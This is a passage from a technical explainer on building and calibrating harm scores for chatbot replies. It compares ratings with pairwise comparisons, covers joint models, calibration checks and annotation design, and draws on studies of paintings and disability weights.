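| Preferences, scaled | 92.7% | 93.2% |
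| Ratings first, then preferences, scaled | 93.7% | 94.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the judgments. Training on ratings produced good RewardBench scores even though the benchmark consists of comparisons, which should favour a model trained on comparisons. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, because the researchers chose each model's training settings by its RewardBench score.

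Longer training alone doesn't explain the gain from using both formats, because the score stayed at about 93% when the researchers used pairs converted from the ratings in the second stage. Extrapolating the weight changes from training on the real preferences raised the score further, to 94.1%.

It is unclear how far these results apply to harm. The training data excluded unsafe content, so the models' performance on the safety pairs had to come from training on helpfulness and from the underlying language model's earlier training. RewardBench also tests only whether a model ranks two replies in the right order, so a model could score 100% and still have no usable harm threshold.

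The models' scores differed more than their accuracies did. The regression model's predictions usually stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression for filtering data by a fixed cut-off and Bradley-Terry models for training a chatbot. For a harm filter, this would favour ratings, provided that raters used the scale consistently.

### Training a classifier on winners and losers

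Developers can also train on comparisons without the Bradley-Terry loss. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, split each pair into two examples, labelling the preferred reply a winner and the other a loser. They then train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single reply whether it won, and use its log-odds as the reward.

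They argue that a reward model only has to put replies in the right order. If a developer generates 500 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, any transformation of the scores that preserves their order leads to the same choice. But such a transformation can change whether replies meet a limit on average cost. Costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, but changing the first to −1 raises the average to 2 while preserving the order.

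In more than 12,000 runs on helpfulness and harmlessness data, classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models. Their accuracy also fell less as errors in the comparisons increased, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the comparisons were wrong.

Comparisons of harm probably contain more errors than that. If the 66.5% agreement on safety in Safe RLHF refers to comparisons, and two raters err independently and equally often, each is wrong about 21% of the time. But Sun and colleagues used existing reward models to simulate raters whose errors depended only on how close two replies were. Human raters also make systematic errors, such as picking the ruder reply, and a classifier would learn these as readily as a Bradley-Terry model would.

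The classifier's scores also lack a zero that means "no harm." Every pair has a winner and a loser, even if both replies are harmless, so a score of zero means that a reply would win about half of its comparisons. A reply's score therefore depends on the other replies in the pool, as it does in best-worst scaling.

They also found that reward models improved when the simulated raters compared replies to different prompts, especially if the replies to each prompt were too similar to tell apart. Such comparisons also help with the zero point, because they link the scales of the prompts. Adding 5 to the score of every reply about diets would now change the predicted result of a comparison with a reply about weapons. One constant for the whole dataset remains unknown, and labels can determine it. People may find these comparisons harder than the simulated raters did, since replies to different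 prompts more often involve different kinds of harm.

### Checking a harm score's calibration

Ji and colleagues checked their cost model by having people grade the safety of replies. The costs rose as the grades got worse, and a cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, where the graders' own boundary between unsafe and safe lay. This is good evidence that the zero point was roughly right on average, but it doesn't show that the predicted probabilities were accurate or that the zero point was right for each kind of harm. It is also somewhat unclear what produced the result, because Ji and colleagues say the cost model learned from comparisons, but their printed formula contains only the label terms.

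For a fuller check, a developer needs replies that the model has not trained on and several yes/no labels for each, based on the written policy. The developer converts each cost C to a probability σ(C), groups replies with similar probabilities, and compares the average prediction in each group with the share of "harmful" labels. For replies with costs near zero, about half of the labels should be "harmful". If a group contains 200 replies with a predicted probability of 30%, about 60 should be harmful, though chance alone could produce a count anywhere from 47 to 73.

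The developer should repeat the check for each kind of prompt. A model that scores all medical replies 2 points too high and all weapons replies 2 points too low may look fairly well calibrated overall. The pair loss can't correct such errors, so they are especially likely in a model that learned mostly from comparisons.

Combining labels and comparisons can also distort the predicted probabilities, even if the zero is right. Suppose 60% of raters label reply A harmful and 40% label reply B harmful, but 95% find A worse in a direct comparison. This could happen if raters perceive severity in much the same way but have different thresholds for harm. The labels alone would give costs of 0.41 and −0.41, a gap of 0.81, while the comparisons alone would give a gap of 2.94. Dai and colleagues' loss gives costs of about 0.86 and −0.86. The model then predicts that 70% of raters will call A harmful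 and 30% will call B harmful, which are both more extreme than the actual 60% and 40%.

The developer can correct this by choosing two numbers, a and b, so that σ(a + b × C) matches the labels on a separate sample. In this example, a is 0 and b is about 0.47. If b is positive, the order of the replies doesn't change. A similar correction can set a threshold for a reward model trained only on comparisons, but it will work poorly if each kind of prompt needs its own constant.

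The replies in the check should resemble the ones the product will produce. The cost model in Safe RLHF matched 85.8% of labels on data with many harmful replies. If it were equally accurate on harmful and harmless replies, and only 3.66% of replies were harmful, it would flag about 168 of every 1,000 replies, only 31 of them harmful. A random sample would also contain few harmful replies, so it is more efficient to label extra replies that the model scores as high-cost and give them less weight in the calculation.

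Developers also need to repeat the check after training the chatbot. Training favours replies with low predicted costs, including harmful replies whose costs the model underestimates, so the new chatbot may produce more of these harmful replies. A sample of the old chatbot's replies would not reveal this increase.

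## How ratings and comparisons can be combined

Labels, ratings and comparisons all depend on perceived severity, so an analyst can use them together to estimate one severity for each reply. Dai and colleagues trained their cost model on this principle, but the principle also works directly on raters' answers, without a neural network.

### One severity behind both kinds of answer

The simplest joint model gives each reply a severity θ and adds one harm threshold, θ₀:

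- chance that a rater labels A harmful = σ(θ_A − θ₀)
- chance that a rater finds A worse than B = σ(θ_A − θ_B)

Here σ is the logistic curve again. The analyst looks for the values that make all the answers together as likely as possible.

Suppose seven out of ten raters label reply A harmful and six out of ten label reply B harmful. In direct comparisons, 18 out of 20 find A worse. With the threshold at 0, the labels alone give severities of 0.85 for A and 0.41 for B, a gap of 0.44. The comparisons alone give a gap of 2.20. The joint estimate is 1.55 for A and −0.10 for B, which puts B just below the threshold. The predicted chances of a "harmful" label are then 82% and 48%. The comparisons move the two replies apart but leave the average chance at 65%, the same as in the labels, because only the labels contain information about the threshold.

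This estimate treats the mismatch between labels and comparisons as chance. If the mismatch comes from differences in raters' thresholds, 70% and 60% are the correct shares. An analyst can allow for this by giving each rater their own threshold, as in the many-facet Rasch model. The model can then fit both a close split in the labels and a lopsided vote in the comparisons.

### When a comparison is worth more than a rating

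Combining ratings and comparisons is useful only if neither format is always more informative. Ratings might be, since two ratings also give the order of two items. Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 100 people per task. Some people gave a number for each item, and others saw the same items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error.

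| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when rating | Time comparing | Time rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
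| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had fewer errors than ratings in every task, so people evidently don't compare two items by first giving each a number. For taglines and search results, which have no right answer, errors were measured by how often people disagreed. The times for comparisons are less impressive than they look, because the comparison version grouped the same items into pairs and so probably asked for half as many answers. If it did, comparing was clearly faster per answer only for spelling mistakes and distances.

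Shah and colleagues also calculated how large the error in the final scores can be. With n ratings spread evenly over d items, the average squared error of the best method is σ_c² × d/n, where σ_c² is the variance of the noise in a rating. The error from comparisons also shrinks in proportion to d/n, so the better format depends on how noisy each kind of answer is and how widely the scores spread. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later version of this work, states explicitly that the numbers of items and judgments don't affect this choice. But the result can't settle which format to use in practice, because the 2014 theorem's upper limit on the error from comparisons is at least 400,000 times its lower limit. The researchers instead recommend a pilot on items with known answers to measure the noise in each format.

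For replies that are close in severity, a direct calculation is more useful. Suppose raters perceive a reply's severity with a variance of σ², and that differences in scale use add a variance of s² to their ratings. The average squared errors are then roughly

- ratings: (σ² + s²) × d/n
- comparisons: 1.57 × σ² × d/n

The factor of 1.57 (π/2) comes from the information lost by recording only which reply is worse and not by how much. For the same number of answers, comparisons do better than ratings if s² is more than 0.57 times σ². If a comparison takes twice as long as a rating because the rater has to read two replies, s² has to be more than 2.14 times σ². So when replies are long, comparisons are worth the extra time only if raters differ much more in how they use the scale than in what they perceive.

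### A simulation in which mixing wins

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) presents SCoRa, a joint model that treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item at the threshold, which the model estimates from the data. Ratings and comparisons can be simple choices or points on a finer scale, such as "much worse". The researchers proved that the estimates respond sensibly to new answers. For example, raising one rating of an item can never lower the item's score relative to the threshold.

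In a test of the model on 100 simulated items, ratings alone, comparisons alone and half of each performed almost equally well when ratings and comparisons cost the same and accuracy mattered equally for all items. Comparisons alone did slightly better.

Combining ratings and comparisons worked better than either format alone after the researchers changed four assumptions. A comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating, the true scores included a few extreme values, and errors on the highest-scoring items counted far more than other errors. The ratings came first, and the researchers used them to pick high-scoring items for the comparisons. The advantage was clearest when items also belonged to five known groups. With a budget of 100,000 units and comparisons costing eight units each, a weighted correlation with the true scores was about 0.6 with either format alone and over 0.9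 with both. The correlation was nearly the same whether comparisons took 10% or 90% of the budget.

This suggests that a developer doesn't need to find the perfect mix, but the budget was so large that using 10% of it for comparisons still left 90,000 ratings, or 900 for each item. The simulation also gave all ratings the same threshold, which leaves out differences between raters. Those differences are the main reason to use comparisons for harm, so the simulation may understate the value of comparisons.

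Comparisons helped because labels give little information about the severity of items far from the threshold. If a reply has a 98% chance of being labeled "harmful", the next label is easy to predict. Comparing two equally severe replies of this kind gives about 13 times as much information about their severity as another label would. Comparisons are therefore useful for finding the worst replies in a batch, or for teaching a model that a detailed bomb recipe is worse than a vague one.

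The argument doesn't apply to replies near the threshold, where a label is as informative as a comparison. Those replies are worth comparing only if raters' thresholds differ.

### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* tested a combination of the two methods on real judgments of Chinese paintings, rather than of harm. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of painting, each judged 50 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and colour. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs and could call a tie.

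| Measure of agreement | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the experts' rankings (Kendall's W) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between rankings from two halves of a panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Good, medium and poor paintings in the right order | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Pairs on which an expert matched the panel's ranking | 0.787 | 0.694 |

Comparisons did better on the first measure in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. In a related analysis, their advantage was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour. If the same pattern holds for harm, comparisons should help more with a vague question such as "how harmful is this?" than with a specific one.

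The experts used the rating scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. The three panels saw different paintings, which may explain part of the spread. But the experts had studied reference paintings for each score beforehand and could look at them again at any time, so examples alone evidently didn't give them a common scale. Some personal habits also remained in the comparisons, since some experts never called a tie and others did so for up to 25.7% of pairs.

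The comparisons also benefited from much more effort. They took about 108 expert-hours, compared with 7 for the ratings, and each expert compared each painting about 24 times but rated it only once. A fairer test converts the ratings into verdicts on the same 612 pairs and looks at each verdict separately. The gap in agreement beyond chance was then smaller, at 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings.

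Even this test doesn't take time into account. Rankings from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with those of the full panel, and rankings from three experts' ratings correlated at 0.910. Across the three panels, the comparisons would take about 22 hours and the ratings about 4. This calculation favors the ratings, because three experts make up more of a five-person panel than one does. Still, the study doesn't show that comparisons give a better ranking for the same money.

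Its method of combining the formats needs few ratings. For each kind of painting and quality, the researchers chose three to six anchor paintings that had average ratings near 2, 3 or 4 and the least disagreement among the experts. They calculated scores from the comparisons with the Elo system and, after each pass through the data, moved each anchor's score 15% of the way back towards its rated level. Finally, they converted each painting's score q into a number between 1 and 5 with the formula 1 + 4σ(aq + b), choosing a and b to fit the anchors.

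As a check, they repeated the work with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The final scores from the two methods differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without the anchors, so the choice of method mattered little with anchors in place. But both methods used the same anchors, so their agreement doesn't show whether the anchors were in the right place. When rating harm, for example, five raters who agree that a reply deserves a 2 may all be more lenient than the developer's policy.

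### Correcting scores that contradict comparisons

Developers who have both ratings and comparisons may find that the two conflict. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to rate videos of robots, and answers to questions about them, from 1 to 5 and also to compare them in pairs. In 20.15% of cases, the ratings put two items in the opposite order from the comparison.

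The researchers trusted the comparisons, which matched human judgments better, and changed the scores as little as possible to fit them. The technique is isotonic regression, which finds the closest set of numbers that never falls along a given order. Suppose comparisons rank four replies from mildest to worst, and their harm scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The 3 and the 2 are the wrong way round, so the method replaces both with their average:

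1, 3, 2, 5 → 1, 2.5, 2.5, 5

If an average is still higher than the next score, the method adds that score to the group and averages again. For example, 1, 4, 3, 1 first becomes 1, 3.5, 3.5, 1 and then 1, 2.67, 2.67, 2.67. This gives the smallest possible total of squared changes.

The correction removed every reversal from the training data by design. A model trained on the corrected data gave consistent scores and comparisons in 71.9% of test cases, compared with 57.3% for an earlier robot reward model. The two models differed in other ways, so the correction may not explain the whole improvement.

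The method has a serious drawback for harm labels near the threshold. Wang and colleagues round the corrected scores to whole numbers, so both replies with 2.5 get a 3. If the policy treats 3 as harmful, the reply that had a 2 is labeled harmful only because of rounding. The method also requires comparisons that don't form circles, such as A being worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Their groups contained at most three items, and fewer than 1% had circles, which experts resolved. With hundreds of replies, an analyst would first have to fit a model such as Bradley-Terry to get a single order.

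The same technique can turn such an order into probabilities of harm. If six replies, ordered from mildest to worst, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the technique gives them probabilities of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. With many labels, this shows where along the order the chance of harm passes 50%, without assuming that this chance follows a logistic curve.

### Disability weights

The largest precedent for combining the formats is the Global Burden of Disease study, which measures the healthy years that people lose to each disease or injury. To count years lived in poor health, it gives each health state a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). The weights published in 1996 came from a small group of health professionals. For the 2010 edition, *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 13,902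 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online.

Respondents read short descriptions of two people and said which one was healthier. The researchers used 379,492 such answers to estimate positions for 220 health states with a model like Thurstone's. These positions had no natural zero or unit, so some online respondents also answered a different kind of question about 30 of the states. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, describe the version they used in a later survey. Respondents choose which of two health programmes has the greater health benefit. One saves 1,000 people from a rapidly fatal illness, and the other saves more people from a lifelong condition, with the number varying from 1,500 to 10,000. If respondents are evenly split when the second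 programme helps 5,000 people, the condition's weight is 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.2. A regression on the 30 states then converted the positions of all 220 into weights.

The weights ranged from 0.003 for the long-term effects of treated fractures to 0.756 for acute schizophrenia. The comparisons were consistent across countries, with results from each survey correlating at 0.9 or more with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. Individual answers were much less stable. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015) report in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* that only 71% of people gave the same answer when a pair was repeated 14 questions later, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scale was stable because it combined many unreliable answers.

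The questions that fixed the scale worked less well. Haagsma and colleagues repeated the survey with 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. When the second programme helped 10,000 people instead of 1,500, the share who chose it rose by only 12 to 19 percentage points, depending on education. Many respondents seem to have answered at random. The researchers therefore took the scale from the 2010 weights, and *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* later took it from the 2013 weights. In the 2010 online survey, 93% of respondents had higher education and all were volunteers. So although the order of the conditions reflects the views of a broad public, their distance from death on the scale depends on a much narrower group.

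Changing the anchor can change the weights substantially. *Establishing disability weights for congenital pediatric surgical conditions* scaled the same Kenyan comparisons in two ways, first using the global weights and then using participants' own answers about how much lifetime they would trade for full health. The weight for undescended testes was 0.115 with the global weights and 0.317 with the participants' answers. For hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, the weights were 0.587 and 0.607. Hydrocephalus was therefore rated about five times as bad as undescended testes under the first scaling and about twice as bad under the second.

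Other criticisms concern what people were comparing. Complete deafness had a weight of only 0.033 in 2010, but this rose to 0.215 when the researchers added difficulties with communication and relating to others to the description. Haagsma and colleagues note that profound intellectual disability has a lower weight than back pain, possibly because some respondents didn't think of it as ill health when asked who was healthier. A high correlation between countries doesn't rule out such a problem if everyone reads the same incomplete description. Similarly, raters who compare the harm of two replies could all overlook a danger that neither the replies nor the instructions mention.

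In *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016) avoided the second kind of question by including "full health" and "being dead" among the states that people compared. A developer could similarly include replies that its policy barely allows or barely prohibits. Such borderline replies should work better than extreme anchors like full health. Nearly everyone prefers full health to any illness, and unanimous votes don't show how far apart two items are.

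### Choosing which pairs to compare

A set of n replies has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 499,500 when n is 1,000. At two minutes per comparison, comparing every pair once would take 16,650 hours. Sorting takes far fewer comparisons. A rater can place a new reply in a ranked list by comparing it with the middle reply, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Each reply in a list of 1,000 needs about ten comparisons, so sorting the whole list takes about n log₂ n, or 10,000.

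In *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (Jang, Chang and colleagues, 2022), two technicians ranked 50 brain scans by how badly movement had blurred them. With sorting, one technician made 206 comparisons and the other 211, instead of the 1,225 needed to compare every pair. One technician's total time fell from 25.1 to 10.6 minutes, proportionally less than the number of comparisons, because each comparison took 2.6 times as long. Agreement between the two technicians was 0.77 with sorting and 0.71 with all pairs.

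The improvement with sorting may not be real, because both technicians started from the same order and the sorting method keeps that order when someone sees no difference between two scans. The researchers shuffled the scans to remove this effect from the other formats, but not from sorting. Sorting also never checks an order it has already inferred, so one early mistake can put a reply in the wrong part of the list.

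Another option is to compare only some pairs and fit a model to the results. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, simulated 1,000 texts with known amounts of bias. Pairing texts with similar provisional scores worked better than pairing them at random. With 12,000 comparisons, the correlation with the true order was 0.92. With 4,759, it was still 0.89 when they dropped the top and bottom 20% of the remaining texts after each round from the eighth onwards. Ranking texts in lists of ten seemed even more efficient, but they counted each list as only five comparisons. This may be fair for a language model but is doubtful for a person who has to keep ten long replies in mind.

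Adaptive pairing, which matches replies with similar provisional scores, can make a scale look more reliable than it is. Suppose raters toss a coin for every pair. After four rounds, about one reply in 16 has won every time, and adaptive pairing then matches these lucky replies with one another. One that wins half of its next comparisons keeps its high score, because its opponents have high scores too. With random pairing, it would face average replies, and winning only half would pull its score down. The adaptive scores therefore stay spread out, and a reliability formula that compares this spread with the estimated error can give a high figure even when the judgments are random. British examiners have reported a reliability of 0.96 for essays marked with adaptive pairing, and researchers have since disputed whether adaptive pairing raises reliability. Developers can avoid the problem by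 having two groups of raters build separate scales, each with its own pairing, and correlating the results.

### A design for 1,000 replies

Suppose a developer has 1,000 replies and 100 hours of rater time. Labeling a reply takes one minute, and comparing two replies takes two. Sorting all the replies once by pairwise comparison would take over 300 hours, so the developer has raters label every reply and compare only those near the harm threshold.

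| Task | Judgments | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Three yes/no labels for each reply | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 15 anchor replies, labelled twice by each rater | 300 | 300 |
| Comparisons near the threshold | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Two more labels for 100 replies that all three raters passed | 200 | 200 |
| 100 replies relabelled by the same three raters | 300 | 300 |
| 100 comparisons repeated | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 4,900 | 6,000 |

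The people who wrote the policy choose the anchors and decide which ones the policy allows. Most anchors should lie close to the threshold. Each rater labels every anchor twice, once early and once late among the ordinary replies, so the labels show how strict the rater is and whether their threshold has moved.

Suppose the three raters disagree about 150 replies. The developer compares each of these with two anchors, one just inside the policy and one just outside, which takes 300 comparisons. The other 700 pair these borderline replies with each other, half at random and half by similar provisional scores. Each borderline reply appears in about 11 comparisons. Most pairs should involve the same kind of harm, with enough mixed pairs to link the scales for different kinds.

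Before starting the comparisons, the developer should look at the anchor labels. If one rater flags 3 of the 15 anchors and another flags 12, their thresholds differ greatly, and comparisons are worth the time. If every rater flags between 7 and 9, the raters could instead use the same 2,000 minutes to give each borderline reply 13 more labels. Those labels would be about as precise as the comparisons and would directly measure how far each reply is from the threshold.

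The analyst then fits a joint model to the ratings and comparisons, with one severity for each reply and one threshold for each rater. Zero on the severity scale is set between the most severe anchor the policy allows and the mildest one it prohibits. Suppose two of three raters label the 500-calorie diet harmful, but both also label most of the allowed anchors harmful. If the comparisons rank the diet as less severe than an allowed anchor, the model will probably place it below zero despite the majority vote.

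The extra labels for replies that everyone passed help the developer check whether the selection missed harmful ones. Three lenient raters can all pass a harmful reply, which would then never reach the comparisons. If the new raters flag many of these replies, the developer should widen the group it compares.

Raters judge items again a week later, with the two sides of each comparison swapped. If they reverse 12% of their own labels, a similar rate of conflict between labels and comparisons may be due to ordinary inconsistency.
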